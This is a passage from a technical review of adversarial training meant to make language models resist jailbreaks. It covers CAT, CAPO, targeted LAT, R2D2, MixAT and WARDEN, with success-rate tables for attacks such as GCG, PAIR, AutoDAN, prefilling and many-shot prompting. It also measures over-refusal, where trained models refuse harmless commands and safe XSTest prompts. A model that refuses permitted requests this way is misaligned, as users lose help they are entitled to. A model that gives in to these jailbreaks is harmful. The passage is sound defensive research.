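$$h=\underbrace{\log\frac{f_\theta(y|x+\delta)}{f_\theta(\hat y|x+\delta)}}_{\text{margin under attack, trained model}}-\underbrace{\log\frac{f_{\theta_0}(y|x)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y|x)}}_{\text{margin without attack, frozen copy}}.$$

DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ with $\sigma$ the logistic function, always rewards a larger $h$. CAPO borrows a variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which sets a target and penalises any distance from it:

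$$L_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.25$ the target is 2, so the trained model under attack should favour the refusal by 2 nats more than the original model did without an attack, making the odds about 7.4 times as high. Xhonneux and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign in front, which is correct for DPO's $\log\sigma$. In front of a square, it would push $h$ away from the target, so a correct implementation omits it.

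Suppose the original model's margin is 10 on the clean prompt and −5 under attack. At the start of training, $h=-5-10=-15$ and the loss is $(-15-2)^2=289$. The loss reaches zero when the margin under attack is 12. If the copy also received the perturbed prompt, its margin would be −5, and the loss would reach zero at a margin of −3, where the harmful answer still scores higher.

In early experiments with DPO's loss, perturbing the copy's input made training unstable. Xhonneux and colleagues suspect that the copy has to assign roughly desirable probabilities to the refusal, which it can only do on the clean prompt. Perturbing the copy's input would also change those probabilities at every update, since each update brings a new perturbation. With a clean prompt they stay fixed, so a developer can compute them once and store them.

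CAPO uses no ordinary conversations in training because its loss keeps the model close to its original probabilities and stops pushing once the target is reached. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target, which is 5 nats at $\beta=0.1$. When Xhonneux and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.5 on Gemma, the MMLU score rose from about 0.25 (chance level) to 0.38, but the model became easier to attack.

### One training step

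Xhonneux and colleagues train with CAT on harmful requests and answers from HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, and on ordinary conversations from UltraChat. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

1. Draw 64 examples, of which 8 are harmful requests and 56 are ordinary conversations.
2. Look up the embeddings of each harmful request. Take ten signed steps that make the harmful answer more likely, and keep each token's shift within the radius.
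3. Run the model on the perturbed request followed by the refusal, which gives the toward loss, and on the same perturbed request followed by the harmful answer, which gives the away loss.
4. Run the model on the ordinary conversations without any perturbation.
5. Add up the weighted losses, compute the gradient with respect to the adapters, and update only those.

The frozen weights take up 4 bits each to save memory. The optimiser is AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. CAT cuts texts off at 256 tokens and makes five passes through the data, or two for Llama-2. In CAPO, all 64 examples are harmful requests. CAPO cuts texts off at 128 tokens and makes 20 passes through a much smaller dataset.

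### What the R2D2 comparison shows about cost

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 in 2024 together with HarmBench. For each harmful request, R2D2 runs five steps of GCG. Each step takes 513 forward passes, 512 of them to score candidate suffixes, and one backward pass, so an attack takes $5\times513+5=2{,}570$ passes. The embedding attack takes 20 passes, ten forward and ten backward. The table gives Xhonneux and colleagues' full comparison.

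| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The "299 times" figure uses CAPO's total, since 165,632,000 divided by 552,960 is 299.5. The ratio for CAT is about 708. CAPO needs more passes because it attacks every example in its batches, while CAT attacks one in eight.

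The difference in actual computing time is probably much smaller. At 1,567.8 seconds per update, 2,000 updates would take about 870 hours on one GPU, but R2D2's developers report 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. That figure appears in the cost table of *MixAT* (2025), whose method combines embedding perturbations with rewritten prompts. The same table lists CAT at 6 hours 40 minutes on two GPUs of the same type, so R2D2 uses about ten times as many GPU-hours. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their own method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. A GPU can score many candidate suffixes in parallel, which may explain why the pass count overstates R2D2's computing time. For budgeting, I expect R2D2 to need ten to forty times as many GPU-hours as these methods, rather than several hundred times as many.

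### Robustness of the five original models

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and an in-context attack. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
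| Gemma (2B) | Original | 70.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42.0 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Original | 25.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 | 85.0 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| | CAPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 65.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
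| | CAT | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| | R2D2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The original table labels the Zephyr row CAPO, but the main text attributes the 10% for PAIR to CAT, so the label is probably a mistake. The text also reports PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40%, not 60%.

None of the training used real text attacks, yet GCG became much less successful on every model. The training was least effective against PAIR. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini and changed it little on Mistral, though CAPO reduced it to zero on Phi-3-mini. An adaptive attack that combines a hand-written template with a search succeeded every time against the original Phi-3-mini but never against the versions trained with CAT or CAPO.

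A later evaluation reversed CAT's advantage over R2D2 on PAIR. When *MixAT* ran PAIR against the released Zephyr models, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. Each evaluation used only 40 requests, but sampling error can't explain a reversal this large, so the two teams must have set up the attack or the models differently.

In the comparison of one and ten inner steps, CAPO's loss without a perturbation gave Gemma almost no protection against GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same control on Phi-3-mini, where GCG's success rate rose by 2.5 points, or one request. Negative preference optimisation, another loss that lowers the probability of unwanted answers, left the rate unchanged on Gemma and lowered it by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini. So almost all of CAPO's protection against GCG on these two models comes from the perturbation. The control doesn't cover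 PAIR or CAT's own loss.

### Targeted LAT on Llama-2 and Llama-3

Targeted LAT applies the same idea to hidden activations. Sheshadri and colleagues give the attack and the model mirror-image losses. Write $P_\delta$ for the probability of an answer when the perturbation is present. The attack minimises

$$-\log P_\delta(\hat y)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(y)\big),$$

and the model minimises the same expression with the two answers swapped, plus a term for ordinary conversations:

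$$-\log P_\delta(y)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(\hat y)\big)+L_{\text{benign}}.$$

Unlike CAT's attack, this one also pushes directly against the refusal.

Sheshadri and colleagues used more varied training data than CAT. They had Mistral-7B write harmful requests, grouped the requests by similarity and kept one from each group. Zephyr-7B wrote the harmful answers. Llama-2 wrote the refusals, so the fine-tuned model doesn't learn a single fixed refusal.

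They compared four kinds of training on Llama-2. Refusal training uses the toward and away terms without any perturbation. The other three add GCG suffixes (R2D2), embedding perturbations, or both embedding perturbations and LAT at four layers. The tests include prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and a many-shot attack, which combines a long series of harmful exchanges with GCG. The table gives mean attack success rates in percent, with standard errors over three random seeds.

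| Model | Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 17.7 | 27.7 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| | Refusal training | 12.2 ± 5.3 | 10.6 ± 3.9 | 21.0 ± 10.4 | 10.2 ± 5.1 |
| | R2D2 | 6.5 ± 0.3 | 7.3 ± 1.6 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 2.6 ± 0.9 |
| | Embeddings | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 4.3 ± 2.1 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.0 |
| | Embeddings and LAT | 2.5 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 1.3 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
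| Llama-3-8B | Original | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| | Refusal training | 14.3 ± 1.0 | 13.5 ± 1.6 | 3.9 ± 1.2 | 3.3 ± 0.9 |
| | Embeddings and LAT | 3.3 ± 1.0 | 6.8 ± 2.1 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 0.0 |

On Llama-2, perturbing the embeddings gives most of the benefit. Adding LAT lowers three of the four rates a little further, but the differences for PAIR and prefilling are well within the standard errors. The difference for GCG is about 2.4 standard errors, so it may be real. Llama-3 had no embeddings-only run, so LAT's own contribution there is unknown.

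Refusal training without a perturbation cut GCG's success on Llama-3 from 19.7% to 3.9%, whereas in the control on Gemma and Phi-3-mini, training without a perturbation did not help. The more varied requests and refusals used for Llama-3 may explain the difference, or Llama-3 may respond better to this kind of training. A developer would need to run the unperturbed version before crediting the perturbation with a gain.

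The rates also depend heavily on which grader is used. The table uses StrongREJECT, a grader based on GPT-4o. With HarmBench's classifier, PAIR succeeded 17.7% of the time against the embedding-trained Llama-2 and 18.0% against R2D2, so the difference between the two models nearly disappears. Even StrongREJECT may count too many attacks as successful. When Sheshadri and colleagues read the answers themselves, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks graded as successful had not really worked.

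They also trained Llama-3 with untargeted LAT, which harmed general performance less than targeted LAT did. It was about as robust or slightly less robust under most attacks, but much less robust under prefilling and GCG. Both of these attacks are designed to get the model to start a particular harmful answer. Targeted perturbations do something similar during training, which may explain why targeted LAT does better against them.

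Other teams may find these results hard to repeat. *MixAT* tested the released Llama-3 LAT model with seven kinds of prompt, and at least one of them succeeded for 40% of the requests, compared with 67.5% for a model retrained with the public code.

### Combining rewritten prompts with perturbations

CAT searches around the original wording of a harmful request. A jailbreak can use completely different wording, whose embeddings may lie far outside that region. *MixAT* therefore moves the centre of the search. It rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then looks for a perturbation around the rewritten version. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of rewritten requests, the allowed inputs are

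$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Half of the batches, chosen at random, use rewritten requests, and the rest use the original ones. The loss is the same as in CAT. When nearly all the batches used rewritten requests, the model could become less robust to plain harmful requests because it was trained on too few of them.

A simpler variant, DualAT, alternates between rewritten requests without a perturbation and original requests with one. The next table compares both methods with training on only one kind of attack. Success rates are percentages of 40 requests, and the last column counts a request if any of seven kinds of prompt, including the plain request, succeeded.

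| Model | Training | Rewritten prompts | PAIR | GCG | Any of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| | R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| | CAT, retrained | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| | Rewritten prompts only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| | DualAT | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| | MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
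| | CAT, retrained | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| | Rewritten prompts only | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 |
| | DualAT | 10.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| | MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 57.5 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| | CAT, retrained | 30.0 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 92.5 |
| | Rewritten prompts only | 10.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 85.0 |
| | MixAT | 0.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 60.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
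| | CAT, retrained | 27.5 | 65.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 |
| | Rewritten prompts only | 35.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| | MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

CAT protects well against GCG but poorly against PAIR, while GCG still succeeds more than half the time against models trained only on rewritten prompts. Combining the two methods corrects most of both weaknesses. DualAT already gets most of the improvement, so the mixture of training data matters more than adding the perturbation to the rewritten prompt. MixAT improves on DualAT by three requests out of 40 on Zephyr and five on Llama-3.

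Some of the low rates come from models refusing too much. After MixAT training, Llama-3 answered 40% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 98%. The retrained CAT model answered only slightly more, at 48%.

The attacks have to keep pace with the model during training. When *MixAT* computed all the adversarial examples in advance on the original model, the rate in the last column rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3. (The text gives 12.5% for the standard Zephyr model where the main results give 15%, a difference of one request.)

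A MixAT run on Zephyr took four hours on two GPUs, less than CAT's 6 hours 40 minutes, but only because it made 300 updates instead of 760. Each update took about 50% longer. Replacing a tenth of the training requests with GCG attacks lowered GCG's success rate on Zephyr from 12.5% to 2.5%, and the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 15% to 7.5%. It also raised the estimated cost of the run from $10.60 to $80.20. That is still cheap for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the extra robustness may be worth the money.

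### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the harmful examples in a batch, so a few requests that still break the model can disappear among many that it already refuses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the attacks unchanged and replace the average. Their method, WARDEN, minimises

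$$\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on example $i$, $\rho$ limits how far the weighting may move from a plain average, and $\kappa$ is a small constant for numerical stability. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during training. In the gradient, each example gets a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and $\lambda+\kappa=1$, the harder one gets 88% of the weight. At $\lambda+\kappa=10$ it gets 55%, close to an ordinary average.

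Zhang and colleagues report the average attack success rate over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. WARDEN lowered this rate most where attacks had succeeded most often against the original method. Adding it to CAPO cut the rate from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr. Adding it to CAT on Mistral cut the rate from 10.0% to about 5.7%. Adding it to MixAT on Zephyr cut the rate from 1.25% to zero, a difference of two successful attacks out of 160. One version of CAT with WARDEN stopped every attack on Llama-3, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. The tests don't include PAIR, so they don't show whether reweighting helps with CAT's main weakness.

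## Measuring the cost on ordinary tasks

Text classifiers often became slightly more accurate after training on perturbed embeddings. Chat models usually get worse at something, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the test. The same training run can lower a model's score on a multiple-choice exam by one or two points and make it refuse half of a set of harmless requests.

### How the chat format hides refusals

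A chat model normally receives a user's message inside a chat template, which marks where the message ends and the answer begins. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations used the template when measuring safety but left it out when measuring ability with tests such as MMLU and ARC. A real product can't switch the template off only for harmless messages, so a model could score well on these ability tests and still refuse almost everything in use.

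ARC's scoring can also hide refusals, because it only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, and a refusal isn't one of them. Suppose a model assigns 98% probability to starting its reply with "Sorry", 1.2% to the right option, and less to any other option. The test counts this as a correct answer, although a user would nearly always get a refusal.

With the template on, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. The CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral refused 20 each, and none of the original models refused any. Xhonneux and colleagues seem to have counted refusals by searching for the word "Sorry", which would miss refusals that don't use it.

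The tests in *MixAT* include scores in both formats. The table gives accuracy in percent for versions of Zephyr-7B.

| Training | MMLU, no template | MMLU, template | ARC-Challenge, no template | ARC-Challenge, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.2 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| R2D2 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 42.1 |
| CAT | 54.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 43.9 |

Without the template, R2D2 looks undamaged on MMLU. With it, R2D2 is almost 8 points behind the original model.

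Multiple-choice tests aren't sufficient even with the template on. With it, the CAT version of Llama-3-8B scored 59.9% on MMLU, compared with 57.6% for the original model, but refused 35% of a set of very simple harmless requests. Exam questions can miss this problem because they look little like the requests the model learned to refuse.

### Harmless requests phrased like harmful ones

Most harmful requests in the training data are commands that begin with words such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", so a model can lower its training loss by refusing commands in general. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this when they chatted with R2D2. The shortcut made the model less useful, because it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also made the model less safe, because it refused a command to explain how to build a bomb but complied when they asked politely.

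They wrote two small test sets to measure the effect. The first, HARMLESS, has 40 harmless commands, such as to explain how to bake a chocolate cake or "kill a linux process". They used the chat template and checked the answers by hand. The second, PoliteHarmBench, rephrases harmful requests politely and adds no other attack. The table also includes MT-Bench, in which another language model grades open-ended answers out of 10.

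| Model | Training | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Harmless commands answered (%) | Polite harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B) | Original | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 5 |
| | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 0 |
| | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 10 |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 |
| | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 10 |
| | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 42.5 |
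| | CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 15 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 52.5 |
| | CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 0 |
| | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5 | – |
| | CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95 | – |

The 99% for Zephyr must be an error, since each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points. In *MixAT*, the released CAT model answered 97.5% of the same requests and R2D2 answered 30%.

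A developer who looked only at MMLU would miss differences in how many harmless commands the models answer. Of the three Zephyr rows, R2D2 has the highest MMLU score but answers by far the fewest harmless commands. The two trained versions of Phi-3-mini have nearly equal MMLU scores, but one refuses 35% of the harmless commands and the other 10%.

The polite requests succeeded against R2D2 in 5 of 40 cases, although GCG never did in the same experiments. They also succeeded against CAT on Mistral in 15% of cases. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic grader marked some harmful answers as safe.

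It isn't clear why R2D2 overfitted to the phrasing so much more than CAT. Both methods train on seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request, so the mix of data can't be the reason. R2D2 started from the Mistral base model, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues started CAT from a finished chat model, which may have limited the overfitting.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A set of 40 plain commands is an easy test. XSTest is harder because its 250 safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. The next table shows scores in percent from *MixAT* before and after CAT, with MT-Bench on a scale of 100.

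| Model | MMLU | Harmless commands answered | XSTest prompts answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 56.2 → 54.8 | 100 → 97.5 | 98.8 → 50.8 | 61.4 → 55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.5 → 52.8 | 100 → 90.0 | 99.2 → 68.8 | 60.0 → 54.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8 → 58.0 | 100 → 65.0 | 98.0 → 48.4 | 73.3 → 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0 → 61.5 | 100 → 90.0 | 94.4 → 73.2 | 75.3 → 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7 → 76.5 | 100 → 92.5 | 99.2 → 52.4 | 85.3 → 71.8 |
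| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1 → 79.7 | 100 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 42.0 | 85.4 → 72.4 |

MMLU scores fall by at most 3 points, while XSTest scores fall by 21 to 57. Zephyr passes almost all of the easy test but fails half of the hard one. The largest model refuses the most XSTest prompts, so increasing model size doesn't seem to solve the problem, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own version of CAT. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 63.8% to 63.7% and XSTest compliance from 66.0% to 46.4%. On Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU fell from 78.9% to 78.7% and compliance from 74.8% to 54.4%. Their compliance rate for the original Llama-3-8B is 32 points below the one in *MixAT*, so the two teams must run or score XSTest differently. This makes an XSTest score hard to interpret without the original model's score from the same evaluation.

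LAT has the same side effect. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several latent methods on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Targeted LAT raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 21.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.0% to 38.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 1.2% to 4.7% on Mistral-7B.

These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The rate after targeted LAT is 3.86 times the original on all three models, allowing for rounding. The multiple is also the same across models for ReFAT (3.00) and for the method of Hu and colleagues (2.75). Independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so some of the rates may not be direct measurements. The direction of the effect fits the other evidence, but the sizes may be wrong.

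Standard tests can also miss over-refusal caused by other kinds of defence. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) includes two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, that refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions on average but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points, respectively.

Sorting refusals by prompt type can show what a model has learned to avoid. *CHASE* (2026) trains a model against jailbreaks that another model writes, and the trained model's refusals on XSTest were concentrated in fiction, role-play and games. Jailbreaks often use the same framings, so the model seems to have learned to refuse based on framing as well as content.

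### Win rates for six models

Refusal counts don't measure the quality of the answers a model does give. Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang tested answer quality in six chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They trained each model with CAT and with their own variant, ER-CAT, which adds the penalty on uneven singular values that their theorem suggests.

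Both methods used harmful requests from HarmBench, ordinary conversations from UltraChat, and a radius of 0.05. Low-rank adapters changed only the embedding table and the query and key matrices. Fu and Wang also loosened the cut-offs on the adversarial losses to preserve more utility.

They then attacked every model with 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, a similar set. They made five attempts per request and averaged the results. GCG, BEAST, GCQ and AutoDAN search for suffixes, while DeepInception and PAIR rewrite the whole prompt. This AutoDAN is a gradient-based method, different from the genetic attack of the same name.

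The utility scores come from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. Llama-3-70B compared each answer with one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is corrected for answer length. A win rate of 50% means the tested model and Davinci003 are equally good. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Training | Win rate | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | AutoDAN | DeepInception | PAIR |
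|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Original | 76.86 | 84.6 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 14.8 | 39.8 | 64.4 |
| | CAT | 36.66 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| | ER-CAT | 65.13 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 90.96 | 74.6 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 43.0 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| | CAT | 15.76 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| | ER-CAT | 29.09 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 16.2 |
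| Llama-2-7B | Original | 86.70 | 41.0 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 30.8 | 24.2 |
| | CAT | 67.51 | 23.6 | 17.2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 13.4 |
| | ER-CAT | 65.76 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 91.14 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 59.8 | 15.6 | 58.5 | 46.2 |
| | CAT | 77.07 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 15.2 |
| | ER-CAT | 74.06 | 16.8 | 15.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 85.99 | 11.2 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
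| | CAT | 45.71 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| | ER-CAT | 29.74 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 63.96 | 41.8 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 15.4 | 21.0 |
| | CAT | 41.75 | 18.0 | 11.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| | ER-CAT | 40.37 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

(The description of the set-up names Llama-3-8B where the results have Llama-3.1-8B.)

CAT lowered the win rate of all six models, but by very different amounts. Mistral's fell from 90.96% to 15.76%, while Qwen's fell only from 91.14% to 77.07%.

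The models that kept the most utility also stayed the easiest to attack. Averaged over the six attacks, the success rate after CAT was about 12% on Qwen and Llama-2, which lost the least utility, and 5% and 2% on Mistral and Llama-3.1, which lost the most. So the same settings may have been harsher for some models than for others. If the radius of 0.05 is an absolute length rather than a fraction of the embedding's length, the attack was stronger on models with shorter embeddings. With only one CAT run per model, it's hard to tell how much utility Mistral would have kept under milder training.

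Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off than CAT, and their results support this for some of the models. On Vicuna and Mistral, ER-CAT nearly doubled the win rate and most attacks succeeded only slightly more often, although PAIR's success rate on Vicuna also doubled. On Llama-2 and Qwen, utility fell by 2 to 3 points and robustness mostly improved. On Llama-3.1, the win rate fell by another 16 points and the average attack success rate hardly changed. Gemma was slightly worse on both measures.

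Even the gains on Vicuna and Mistral may not come from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight should preserve utility on its own. Varying the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 produced no clear trend, and Vicuna's win rate was already 59% at the lowest setting, compared with 37% under CAT. Fu and Wang suggest that the AdamW optimiser hides the effect because it normalises the gradient. But AdamW cancels only changes in the overall scale of the loss, not in the relative weight of its terms. A CAT run with the adversarial loss weighted at 0.1 would show whether the lower weight explains the gains.

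The same sweep roughly shows how noisy the results are. GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 16.4% with a penalty weight of 0.5, 30.0% with 0.6, and 17.0% with 0.8, so differences of 2 or 3 points between CAT and ER-CAT mean little.

### Why multiple-choice scores hold up

Fine-tuning can change how a model writes and when it refuses while leaving most of its knowledge intact. Multiple-choice questions can miss these changes because they only require the model to rank a few options correctly. For an open-ended question, the model has to either refuse or generate an answer, which can run to hundreds of tokens.

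Refusals could explain much of the loss in win rate. If a refusal always loses the comparison and the other answers are as good as before, the win rate is proportional to the share of instructions answered. Qwen would then be refusing about 15% of instructions and Mistral 83%. That is plausible for Qwen but seems too high for Mistral, because the CAT version of Mistral in *MixAT* answered 90% of harmless commands and 69% of XSTest, although that was an older release of the model. The answers Fu and Wang's Mistral gives are probably also worse than before.

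The experiments in *MixAT* suggest that the ordinary conversations used in training cause part of the loss. The version of Zephyr trained only on rewritten prompts, without a perturbation, still answered 94% of XSTest, but its MT-Bench score fell from 61.4 to 54.1, slightly further than under CAT. On Qwen2.5-32B, the same training lowered MT-Bench from 85.4 to 71.6, compared with 72.4 under CAT. Neither refusals nor the perturbation can explain most of those losses. Both kinds of training include fine-tuning on UltraChat, whose answers may be worse than the model's original ones. In line with this, a version of LAT that keeps the model close to its original predictions lost less than 3 points on MT-Bench with Qwen2.5-14B, while CAT lost 13.5.

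The opposite pattern occurred in the *MixAT* experiments when this version of LAT was applied to Zephyr. The model's MT-Bench score held at 62.1, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy dropped from 81.0% to 50.3%, possibly because the training preserves the model's behavior only inside the chat template and this ARC test ran without it. Testing without the template can therefore exaggerate damage as well as hide it.

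### Tracing the trade-off

Xhonneux and colleagues traced the trade-off between robustness and utility with their seven versions of Gemma, trained with CAPO at different radii and values of $\beta$. They measured robustness by the loss on the harmful answer after a GCG attack, where a high loss means the attack failed to make the answer likely.

As $\beta$ rose to 0.5, this loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8, while MMLU recovered from chance level almost to the original model's score.

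The sweep over the radius covers an even wider range, from a loss of 14.9 and an MMLU score of zero to a loss near zero and an MMLU score of about 39%. A score of zero is worse than guessing, so in that case the model had probably stopped answering with any of the four letters.

The main text and the appendix disagree about which end of the sweep had the larger radius, and the results for the main Gemma model don't resolve this. At a radius of 0.1, the model scored 37.5% on MMLU, which is consistent with the appendix, but training also cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 17.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a loss near zero. The sweep is good evidence that the trade-off exists, but developers can't use it to choose a radius. It also measures utility only with MMLU and without the chat template, so it would miss over-refusal.

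A developer who has trained a low-rank adapter can get a rough curve of robustness against utility without further training, by replacing $W+BA$ with $W+\lambda BA$ and varying $\lambda$. In *MixAT*, $\lambda$ ran from 0 (the original model) to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. Attacks succeeded less often as $\lambda$ grew, but above 1 the models lost much of their utility through over-refusal. For the MixAT version of Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of utility. Separate training runs at milder settings might give a better curve.

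Hu and colleagues varied the number of inner steps and the weight of the term that protects ordinary conversations, then plotted robustness against XSTest compliance. In their main results on Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded for 36% of the harmful requests with their method and 88% with CAT. This comparison is fair because both models complied with 46.4% of XSTest prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rates were 18% and 93%, but their model complied with 46.4% of XSTest prompts and the CAT model with 54.4%, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more often.

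### A checklist

1. **Chat format.** Use the chat template in every test, for ability as well as safety. Run the original model in the same format.
2. **Harmless look-alikes.** Test both plain commands and prompts that sound dangerous, and add politely phrased harmful requests. Use a few hundred prompts. Even if a model answers 40 out of 40, its true refusal rate could be as high as 7%.
3. **Open-ended quality.** Compare answers directly with those of the original model, as Chen and colleagues did, so that 50% means no change. A win rate against a much weaker model can stay high while answers get worse. Count refusals separately from poor answers.
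4. **Reasoning tasks.** Include problems that take many steps, such as mathematics or coding, and have the model write out its solution. Small losses add up. If the chance of getting each step right falls from 99.5% to 99%, the chance of completing 20 steps falls from 90% to 82%. Report each task separately, because an average can hide a large drop on one of them.
5. **Several seeds.** Train at least three times with different random seeds. In *MixAT*, three otherwise identical runs answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest prompts, while their multiple-choice averages stayed within 0.6 points of each other. Sampling error on 250 prompts is only about 3 points, so most of that spread comes from training.
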